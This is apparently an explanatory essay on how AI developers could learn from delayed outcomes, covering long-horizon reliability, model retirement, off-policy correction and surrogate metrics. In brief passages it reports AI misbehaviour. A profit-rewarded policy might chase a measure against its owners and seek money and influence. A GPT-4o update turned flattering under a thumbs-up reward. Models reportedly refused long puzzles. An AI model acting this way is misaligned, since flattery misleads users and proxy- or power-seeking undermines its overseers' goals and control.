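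His third suggestion is that longer tasks require traits besides intelligence, such as persistence and familiarity with tools, which developers may be able to instil cheaply. He thinks that training on longer and longer records of agents at work may have made models less likely to give up. Some evidence suggests that models can also be too persistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on recordings of different lengths. On one text-editing task, the model from the 8K setting succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 rounds of interaction, while the model from the 16K setting succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1 rounds. On another task, the 16K model often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the program trying to fix it.

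These explanations are plausible, but Goedecke offers them as possibilities, and developers publish too little about their training to settle the question.

### Small gains in reliability

Another explanation is that a small improvement in each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error. It completes H steps with probability pᴴ, so the length at which its success rate falls to s is

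H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% reliability per step, the model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9% the figure is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% about 6,930. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point, but the model can then complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while gains on short tests shrink.

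The formula does not explain how developers achieve the improvement. The horizon can double every 89 days only if they also halve the per-step error rate every 89 days. A model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it can complete only about 10 steps when the success rate for the whole task has to be 99%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

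Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models did better with long records that were correct, but errors in the record still affected them. Because one mistake makes the next more likely, these models' errors are not independent, and the formula overestimates how far they can get.

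Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have reduced its influence. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would correspond to about 99.99% reliability per step.

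The formula can also be too pessimistic. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% and its 50% length is 693 steps instead of 69. The formula can also underestimate success on long tasks when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 95% reliable on the other half. It completes 79% of ten-step tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 10% of 100-step tasks. It would actually complete about 46%, almost all of them from the easier half.

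In an Apple study, reasoning models failed on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Sinha and colleagues attribute these failures to mistakes in carrying out a correct plan, while Goedecke says the models identified how many steps were needed and refused to try. Making each step more reliable would fix only the execution mistakes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their addition task is necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

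### From short tasks to long ones

If a skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones, developers can avoid much of the cost of long episodes. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that required the same decision rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions alone made training severely unstable, which they attribute to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

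Shortening the tasks made training more stable, whether by letting the agent use actions that bundle several steps or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Kim and colleagues report better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on the shorter versions could often solve longer ones without further training. However, the design makes this transfer easier because the rules stay the same as the task grows.

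Other work lengthens the tasks artificially. *h1* joins simple mathematics problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next. It rewards only the final answer and makes the chains more complex as training proceeds. Training on chains of grade-school problems improved accuracy on competition problems. *Reasoning Cache* trains models on short stretches of reasoning and has them work in repeated rounds, relying on their ability to summarize. These models could use reasoning about ten times as long as any in their training.

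*Horizon generalization* is the ability to reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links this ability to policies that take the same actions toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the way there. For example, a traveller who knows how to reach the station can begin a journey to another country by going there. But this approach fails if the distant goal requires a different start, such as applying for a visa a month earlier.

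Transfer can also fail on simple tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate correct workflows of length 4. The model completed all 20 test tasks of that length, but only 5 of 20 at length 8 and none at length 16. Training on workflows of length 16 raised its score at that length to 17 of 20, so the model could learn the longer tasks.

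Compounding errors alone cannot explain these failures. If a constant error rate per step had caused the 25% success rate at length 8, the model would have succeeded 50% of the time at length 4, but it had a perfect score there. It had apparently learned something that worked only at the length it was trained on. The experiment trained a small model to imitate examples, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on larger models would fail in the same way.

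Training on longer tasks also has limits. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that the benefit of allowing more interaction during training levelled off on two benchmarks, at a point that depended on the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that do well on short and medium tasks often break down when a long task has many interdependent actions. Chen and colleagues' survey of long tasks leaves open whether reliability over long horizons scales at all.

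### From 100 days to 10,000

The same question arises for periods too long for any training run. Suppose a developer trains a policy on outcomes up to 100 days away, then uses it for decisions whose effects last 10,000 days, or about 27 years. AI safety researchers have discussed several ways in which the policy might extend:

- It could acquire money and influence now, which are useful for almost any later purpose, and repeat a shorter plan from the next day on.
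- It could apply a short-term prediction repeatedly, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction.
- It could reason from general facts about which actions are good over 10,000 days, as people do about events they have never experienced.
- It could group days into weeks and weeks into months in the same way that it learned to group seconds into minutes, then continue to years.

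Training on gradually longer periods would tend to remove ways of reasoning that don't extend to longer periods. But the risk of error compounds when predictions are repeated. Covering 10,000 days takes 100 predictions of 100 days each, and if each has an independent 99% chance of being adequate, the chance that all of them are adequate is only about 37%.

A short training period may also leave out events and trends that matter later. A policy can learn about recessions only if some occur in its training data, and a change too slow to notice over 100 days may have the largest effect over 27 years. Language models can get some of this knowledge from written history, which covers decades in a few pages. That may help a model predict distant effects, but it still has to learn from the reward which predictions to act on.

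A policy's goals may extend to longer periods along with its skills. If it is rewarded for a company's measured profit after 100 days, it might learn to pursue that measure over decades, even where it conflicts with what the owners want. Acquiring money and influence would serve either the measure or the owners' goal, so success over longer periods would not show that the policy had learned the intended goal. Researchers who expect models to plan beyond their training horizon may therefore still advise against training methods that rely on their doing so.

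## What happens when a consequence arrives after the model has been retired?

If a model gives bad advice and the harm appears a year later, the developer has probably replaced the model by then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. In September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT, Work and Codex on 14 October, 174 days after its release. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* confirms that the retirement took place that day. Developers kept access to GPT-5.5 through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models. In late November endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifetimes, still listed the model as active there. A specialized version for life-science research also stayed in use.

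### Model lifetimes and outcome delays

GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT was not unusually short. The table gives the retirement dates OpenAI set for four of its models and how many days after release each date fell.

| Model | Released | Retirement from ChatGPT | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 (497 days) | 11 December 2026 (604 days) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 (190 days) | 11 December 2026 (491 days) |
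| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 (119 days) | 1 April 2027 (505 days) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 (174 days) | none announced by late November |

Models last longer in the API partly because businesses build software on them. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, though a preview model may get only two weeks. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 each retired exactly one year after the date in the model's name. As of mid-October 2026, Anthropic did not guarantee any active model's availability beyond 7 October 2027. Some older models lasted much longer, including GPT-4, which stayed in OpenAI's API for 43 months.

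Many important outcomes take longer than any of this. A student who follows a model's advice to study nursing may need three years to qualify. Doctors often judge cancer treatments by how many patients are alive after five years. A database design may work well until the company has ten times as many customers. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in nine steps between August 2025 and November 2026, about one new version number every 52 days. At that pace, the nursing student would qualify about 21 versions after the one that gave the advice.

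Developers also have an economic reason not to stretch training until such outcomes arrive. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. A short calculation reproduces the estimate. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a rate g. A run of length L starts L earlier, so its effective computation is proportional to

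L e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware at a given price by a factor of 1.35. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length about 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the best length ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027.

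The estimate limits how long it makes sense to train one model. A developer can keep collecting outcomes past that limit while it trains other models. But holding back a finished model until its outcomes are known would make it less competitive. At the same rates, a model released a year after its training would compete with newer ones that got about four times as much effective computation for the same money.

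### Learning from another model's actions

An outcome that arrives after a model is retired comes too late to correct the policy that acted. OpenAI could in principle resume training GPT-5.5 if it has kept the weights, but users would already have switched to other models. The outcome can only help train a successor or inform the people who build one. For the successor, the retired model's records are off-policy data, because a different policy chose the actions.

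The old policy determined how often each action appears in the data. In the key-and-door example, the old policy took the key 25% of the time and had an average return of 2.5. If a successor takes the key 75% of the time, its average return is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5, but the old records still average 2.5. *Importance weighting* corrects for the difference by multiplying each return by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action taken to the old policy's. Episodes with the key get a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the others get 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The weighted average is 0.25 × 3 × 7 + 0.75 × 1/3 × 1 = 5.5, which matches the successor's average return.

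An episode with many actions needs the product of all the ratios:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.006. One episode of the first kind can outweigh 20,000 of the second, even though the two policies differ only slightly at each step. For a 23,000-token response, a ratio of 1.001 per token gives a weight of nearly 10 billion.

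Weights this extreme may be rare, since a typical episode contains ratios both above and below 1. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the new one chooses the first 52.5% of the time. The ratios are then 1.05 and 0.95, and 1,000 old episodes are worth about 780 new ones for estimating an average. If the new policy chooses the first action 60% of the time, they are worth only about 20. Importance weighting can work between versions of a model separated by a small update, but it is much less useful between models a year apart.

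Developers can reduce the noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 10, the episode that should count 131 times counts 10 times. But the cap also biases the estimate, because it removes weight from the behaviour that the successor is more likely to show. Developers can instead train a model to predict the return and use the weights only to correct its errors. If the predictions are good, these errors are small, so large weights add less noise.

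A learner can also reduce a long response to the one decision that mattered. If the old model recommended nursing in 60% of similar conversations and its successor does so in 30%, the weight for that recommendation is 0.5, however many tokens the conversation contained. This assumes that the wording didn't affect the outcome, which seems reasonable for advice about what to study but less so for an attempt to calm an angry customer.

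None of these corrections can supply an outcome for an action the old model never took. If the successor can run a program that its predecessor could not, the old records contain no results from running it. The value of an old action can also change when a new model continues the work. For example, a complicated software design may have failed because the model that maintained it kept introducing bugs, and a more capable successor might maintain the same design without trouble.

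Some lessons do not depend on which policy acted. If a database design fails at ten million records, a successor model can learn this from a written account, without importance weights, once somebody has established that the design caused the failure.

### Successes that have not happened yet

When a developer examines last month's records, many outcomes are still unknown. Statisticians call such records *censored*. A learner that counts these unknown outcomes as failures will underestimate the success rate, and the error is largest for the newest data.

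Suppose 30% of cases eventually succeed, and the delay before a success follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. After t days, the share that appears successful is

0.3 × (1 − e^(−t/60))

| Days since the action | Cases that appear successful | Chance that a case without a success will still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| 60 | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| 120 | 25.9% | 5.5% |
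| 180 | 28.5% | 2.1% |

A new model's cases are always more recent than its predecessor's. If a developer compared 30-day-old cases from a new model with 180-day-old cases from the old one, the new model's success rate would appear to be less than half the old model's, even if the two were equally good.

The error also favours actions that work quickly. Suppose another action eventually succeeds in only 20% of cases, but with a mean delay of 10 days. At day 30, it appears successful in 19% of cases, compared with 11.8% for the slower action, which does not overtake it until about day 66. Delayed harms have the opposite effect and make an action look better than it is. For example, software that will corrupt a customer's records after six months counts as a success until then.

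Online advertisers met this problem early, because a person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. In *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle of the advertising company Criteo proposed learning two things together: the probability p(x) that a case with features x eventually succeeds, and the rate λ(x) at which successes arrive. A success after d days contributes

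p(x) λ(x) exp(−λ(x)d)

to the likelihood of the data. A case that has shown no success after u days contributes

1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λ(x)u)

The first part, 1 − p(x), is the chance that the case will never succeed, and the rest is the chance that it will succeed later. Training fits the functions p and λ to make all the observations as likely as possible. A case that hasn't succeeded therefore counts only weakly as a failure at day 30 but almost fully at day 180.

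The model has difficulty estimating the eventual success rate when all the cases are recent. A success rate of 60% with a mean delay of 137 days would also make 11.8% of cases appear successful at day 30. The two possibilities differ slightly in how the successes are spread over the month, but telling them apart would take about 7,000 cases, and that figure assumes exponential delays, which many outcomes don't have. No nursing student qualifies in the first month, for example, so first-month data contain no information about the eventual rate. Yoshikawa and Imai's *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the exponential assumption and estimates the shape of the delays from data, but this still requires some cases old enough to show that shape.

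Systems that train continuously need a label for each case as soon as the case arrives. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (Ktena and colleagues at Twitter, 2019) studied methods that first record every case as a failure, then add a second copy labeled as a success if one occurs. If 30 of 100 cases succeed, the training data contain 100 failures and 30 successes, so the model estimates a success rate of b = 30/130, or 23%. The formula b/(1 − b) recovers the true 30%. It corrects for the duplicate labels but not for successes still to come, so if only 11.8 successes per 100 cases have arrived, it returns 11.8%.

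These methods also assume that the developer keeps observing each case. If people close their accounts when their projects fail, the developer loses track of failures more often than successes. Waiting longer does not fix this, because those outcomes never enter the records.

### Separating the model from everything else

Even a complete record of outcomes does not show how much of each outcome the model caused. Suppose 30% of people who get job-search advice from one model find work within six months. A year later, the figure for its successor is 27%. If a drop in hiring reduced everyone's chances by 6 percentage points in the meantime, the successor's advice was 3 points better.

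A developer can remove the effect of the job market by running both models at the same time and randomly assigning users to them. Detecting a difference between 30% and 33% at two standard errors requires about 1,900 people per model, and detecting a one-point difference requires about 17,000. The developer has to assign users before the older model retires but can keep collecting results afterwards.

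Without random assignment, the people who use each model may differ. According to Releasebot, when OpenAI made GPT-6's answers more concise and less flattering in October 2026, the change reached people on its free and cheapest plans. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they exceed their message limits. A comparison of the old and new versions would therefore partly compare people who pay more with people who pay less.

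It can also be hard to tell which model gave the advice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, brought it back after some users asked for more time, then retired it again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). One long conversation can therefore contain advice from several models, and the person who followed the advice may remember only that it came from ChatGPT.

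The label on the screen may not identify the model that acted. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained that a menu option had changed models without warning. The reply explained that the Medium, High and Extra High reasoning options now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol for eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 Instant remained the default for quick answers.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. It also reduced thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by accident, for a third. It corrected that mistake on 4 February. Someone investigating a bad answer from that January needs to know which instructions and thinking time applied on the day.

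To attribute a late outcome, a developer would need at least the following records.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, instructions and settings | Identifies the policy that acted |
| Everything the model received, including files, images and tool results | Reconstructs the situation in which it chose |
| The action and its probability | Allows importance weighting |
| The reason this user got this version | Helps to separate the model's effect from differences between users |
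| What the user did with the answer, and which people or models worked on the task later | Shows whether the action could have affected the outcome |
| The result, its date and the date of the last check | Distinguishes a failure from a result that is still pending |

The text of the conversation covers only part of this, and a developer may not be able to tell from text logs alone even whether an action helped or hurt, as in the example of the two buttons. Keeping the full set would intrude on users' privacy. To find out whether medical advice worked, for example, a developer would have to keep a person's questions for years and link them to that person's later health.

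If several models worked on one task, the developer would also need records of what each one inherited. Suppose GPT-5.5 designs a program in May, GPT-5.6 Sol extends it in August, and a change by GPT-6 Sol destroys some data in November. A developer that had saved the program at each handover could test whether the same change would have destroyed data under a different design. If it would have, GPT-5.5's design deserves little of the blame.

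A critic could also divide the credit by estimating the chance of a good result from the state of the program at each handover. Each model would get credit for the change in that estimate during its own period. This is temporal-difference learning with a different policy for each period. It avoids multiplying probability ratios over the whole history, but the estimates depend on how well later models handle the program, so they become outdated when the maintainer changes.

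### What developers keep

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. With the weights and the full context of a decision, the company could later recompute how likely the model was to act as it did, which importance weighting requires. It could also rerun the model from the same point to see whether a bad decision was typical or rare. Outside researchers usually lose this option when a model is retired, and Anthropic lists their loss of access for comparative studies as one of the downsides of retirement.

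Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, as an exception, kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company cannot keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. OpenAI sometimes offers customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

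Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and preserves the transcripts along with an analysis of how each model's deployment went. Developers of later models could learn about known problems from that analysis, but they would need records of individual cases to train a successor on outcomes. Customers can export their API usage, broken down by model and API key. The export helps them find programs that still call a retiring model, but it does not show whether the model's answers turned out well.

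How long a developer keeps conversations matters as much as whether it keeps the weights. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' conversations for five years if they allowed their use in training, and for 30 days if they declined. Five years is long enough for a student to finish a nursing course. With a 30-day limit, the developer would have deleted the conversation before most of the outcomes discussed here arrived.

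A company that uses a developer's models often knows which customers stayed or which repairs lasted, so it can keep its own records and link them to results. But it may be unable to train those models on them. OpenAI, for example, is closing self-serve *fine-tuning*, which lets customers train its models further on their own data. Active customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027, and a fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. A company in this position could still train a model whose weights it holds, or include what it has learned in its instructions to the next model.

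The best-known systems that learn from deployment use feedback that arrives almost immediately. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it trained its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted each suggestion. Releasing a new version and collecting enough responses took one and a half to two hours, so nearly all the data came from the current version of the model. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But a programmer accepts a suggestion within seconds and may not discover a flaw in it for months.

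Developers also use early results to decide whether to keep a model in service. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 partners, who could report only what had happened by then. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring detected more content flags.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept agreeableness in check. A user can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up within a minute and find out a year later that the plan it praised was bad.

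## Can early measurements stand in for outcomes that are months or years away?

Within days or weeks, developers can often measure something better than a thumbs-up, such as whether the user came back or followed the advice. Statisticians use the term *surrogate* for an early measurement that predicts or replaces a later outcome. Medical researchers have long used surrogates. A heart drug trial, for example, may measure cholesterol because heart disease takes much longer to appear.

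### The surrogate index

In a 2019 working paper, the economist Susan Athey and three co-authors combined several early measurements into one prediction, the *surrogate index*. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, write it as

Ỹ = E_H[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what the developer knew about the person beforehand. The subscript H means the average comes from historical records, in which the late outcome is already known. The developer then runs a short experiment with a new treatment and calculates Ỹ for everyone in it. The estimated late effect is the average Ỹ with the treatment minus the average without it.

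Suppose a language-learning app has records that link activity in the first week to subscriptions a year later. The numbers are invented.

| Active days in the first week | Still subscribed after a year | Users of the old version | Users of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 2–4 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 5–7 | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The index predicts that 58% of the new version's users will still subscribe after a year, compared with 54% of the old version's. After one week, the developer can therefore estimate that the new version raises one-year retention by 4 percentage points.

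The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions:

- The comparison between treatments is fair. Everyone has some chance of getting each version, and people with the same X do not differ systematically between versions. Random assignment ensures this.
- The early measurements carry the whole effect. For people with the same S and X, the version they got makes no difference to the forecast of Y. This fails if the new version also hides the cancel button, which keeps people subscribed without making them more active.
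- The link between early and late is stable. People with the same S and X have the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the old records. This fails if a free competitor has appeared since then.

The developer controls only the first assumption. Yang and colleagues note that nobody can test the second directly, and they expect that the third often doesn't hold exactly.

### The surrogate paradox

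Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a news site's users are loyal and half are casual. Loyal users click on 10 articles a week, and 80% of them still use the site a year later. Casual users click on 4, and 50% of them stay. The records don't show who is loyal, so six extra weekly clicks appear to raise retention by 30 percentage points, or 5 points per click.

The site then switches to clickbait headlines, and everyone clicks on two more articles a week. The index predicts that retention will rise from 65% to 75%. But clicking never caused anyone to stay, and the misleading headlines lower retention by 3 points in each group, so overall retention falls to 62%. This is the *surrogate paradox*: the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse.

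The index is wrong here for two reasons. It counts the effect of loyalty as an effect of clicks, which produces the predicted gain of 10 points. It also omits the 3-point loss, because the harm does not pass through clicks. Recording which readers are loyal would correct only the first error. Clicks make no difference within each group, so the index would then predict no change instead of the loss. To detect the harm, the site needs an early measurement that the harm affects, such as how quickly readers leave an article after opening it.

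*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from online platforms and universities, describes a similar experiment that Facebook ran on real users. Facebook weakened the quality controls in its ranking, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months. In both cases, the early measurement was activity itself, so choosing a measure close to the final goal does not prevent the paradox.

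Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and that published work overstates them because they make interesting stories. They expected reversals mainly in content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge there is little systematic public evidence. Companies usually stop an experiment early if the results look very bad, so they have few long-run records of harmful changes.

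Changes in the size of an effect are more common. A feature at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads could more than double between two months and a year. On social media, changes to content ranking may take about a month to reach half their long-run effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, a seven-day test shows only about 15% of it.

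### Correcting for a hidden cause

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, try to correct the mistake about loyalty without observing loyalty itself. Their method needs two indirect indicators of the hidden cause. One, W, reflects the hidden cause but has no other connection with the treatment or the early measurements. The other, Z, has no effect of its own on the outcome. The method looks for a function h that satisfies

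E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

in the historical records, then uses h in place of the ordinary index. Simply adding W to the ordinary index would remove only part of the hidden cause's influence, because W is a noisy measure of it. Z helps to separate the hidden cause from the noise in W.

Hung and Chen tested this on data from a randomized trial of Job Corps, an American job-training program for disadvantaged young people. They split the data in two and hid the late outcomes in one part and the treatment in the other, so they could compare each method's estimate with the trial's own result. The early measurements were earnings and employment in years 2 and 3. The table gives the estimated effects in year 4, with standard errors in parentheses.

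| Method | Weekly earnings | Share of weeks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement in the trial | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.9 points (1.1) |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.8 points (0.7) |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.5 points (2.0) |

Hung and Chen attribute the standard index's error to the earnings trainees gave up while in the program. In the historical records, low early earnings are partly a sign of low ability, so the index counts the trainees' lost earnings too heavily against the program. The corrected estimates are much closer to the trial's result but imprecise. The 95% interval for earnings runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate.

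The method still assumes that the whole long-term effect comes through what the early measurements capture. In the clickbait example, it could at best correct the prediction from +10 points to 0, so it would still miss the 3-point loss.

A company that has run many long experiments can learn the link from those instead. Random assignment gives each group about the same share of loyal users, so comparing the changes in clicks with the changes in retention mostly avoids the problem. Sigerson and colleagues prefer this approach where possible, but it needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements, and few companies have that many.

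When effects are small, chance differences between groups can bring back the misleading link between clicks and retention. A group that happens to contain a few more loyal users will have both more clicks and higher retention. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the link appears even in placebo experiments, where both groups get the same treatment. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the two measurements don't share the same chance differences.

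### Two weeks of data for a two-month decision

Netflix tests changes to its recommendations by randomly assigning users to different versions, a method known as A/B testing. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 of these tests, with 1,098 treatment groups. They used an *autosurrogate*, which predicts a measure from its own early values. They predicted the average over 63 days from the daily values for the first 14 days.

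The index led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day result about 95% of the time. That figure makes the index look better than it is, because most changes had no significant effect and a finding of "no effect" on both dates counts as agreement. For changes worth launching, the index had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. For every 100 launches the 63-day results supported, relying on the index would have led to 65 and missed 35. It would also have led to about 17 launches that the 63-day results did not support. None of the changes launched using the index would have had a significantly negative 63-day result.

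Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing more than makes up for the missed launches. Finding the same number of good changes would take about 53% more tests, but a two-week cycle allows up to four times as many. They assume that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones, that extra tests cost little, and that the effects of separate changes add up.

The comparison also favours the index because the 63-day average includes the 14 days that the index uses, so the two results share some of their noise. And two months is short compared with the two years Facebook's experiment took to show lower activity.

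Sigerson and colleagues report that autosurrogates are often hard to improve on and that companies tend to prefer them to more elaborate indices, partly because managers want to know why a metric has changed. Autosurrogates work less well for rare events such as travel bookings. A person who books one trip a year is unlikely to book it in the first week, so the platform needs other signs of intent.

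### Choosing who gets a discount

Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount to discourage them from leaving. In August 2018, they cut the weekly price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. They chose the 806 at random, but gave subscribers who seemed likely to leave a higher chance of being chosen.

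Early revenue alone is misleading here because the discount costs up to $15.52 per subscriber in the first eight weeks, and any benefit comes later, when people who would otherwise have left are paying full price. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, including how many articles each person read in each of 20 sections of the website.

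After 18 months, Yang and colleagues compared the index-based policy with one trained on actual 18-month revenue. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. The index-based policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the data do not show a clear difference. But a loss of $24 would matter, since the researchers predicted that their policy for three-year revenue would gain about $40 per subscriber.

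Policies based on an index with at least two months of data did significantly better than giving no discounts. Policies based on an index with only one month of data did not, probably because nobody had yet seen the price go back up. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months also showed no detectable gain. The results therefore depended on how the researchers used the early data as well as how long they waited.

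An index can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right decision. If a discount gains $20 from one type of subscriber and the index predicts $60, the policy offers the discount either way. The policy loses money only where the index gets the sign wrong, and then it loses the true difference between the two choices. If that difference is only $1 per person, even a frequent mistake costs little. A developer who has to weigh the gain against a separate cost also needs the size to be right.

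### Learning before the outcome is complete

The Netflix and *Boston Globe* studies both made their predictions after a fixed waiting period. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) instead update their predictions every day, using what they call *progressive feedback*. Their goal was to recommend podcasts on Spotify that people would keep listening to for 60 days. A show that came out last week has no complete 60-day records, but its incomplete, or censored, records still contain useful information about the days so far.

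Their model estimates the shares of a show's new listeners who listen on day 1, day 2 and so on up to day 60. Older shows with complete records provide a starting estimate of these shares and of how they vary together. When a new day's data arrive, Bayesian updating adjusts the estimates for all 60 days, including those still to come, and reduces their uncertainty.

For example, suppose shows average 10 listening days per new listener, with a standard deviation of 3, and first-week listening has a correlation of 0.8 with this total. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, its expected total rises to 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4 days. With enough listeners to average out chance, the standard deviation of that estimate falls to 3 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.8 days, which is 60% of the original. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected loss from recommending the wrong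 shows, and early data reduce this limit by the same proportion.

The algorithm uses the remaining uncertainty to explore. For each user, it draws a plausible value for every show from its current estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw. This way, a new show whose value is still uncertain gets some listeners.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with Spotify data on 200 shows. An algorithm that considered only whether listeners came back on the second day kept choosing poor shows, however long it ran. One that waited for complete outcomes did about as badly until day 60, then improved. The algorithm with progressive feedback did almost as well as an idealized one that received all 60 days of data immediately. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its starting estimates with uninformative ones, it lost its advantage over waiting. It therefore learned faster because its original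 estimates drew on the link between early and late listening in older shows.

When new shows kept replacing old ones, the algorithm that waited did no better than the second-day algorithm even after 60 days, because it was always learning about shows that were about to disappear. A developer that replaces its models every few months has a similar problem.

Spotify then ran a live A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users over two months. The existing system learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and used a generic estimate for newer shows. The new system also learned from the partial records of people who had discovered a show more recently. For recently released shows, it raised the number of listening days per recommendation, counted over 60 days, by more than 50%. Across all shows, the increase was 7%, although slightly fewer recommendations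 led people to try a new show.

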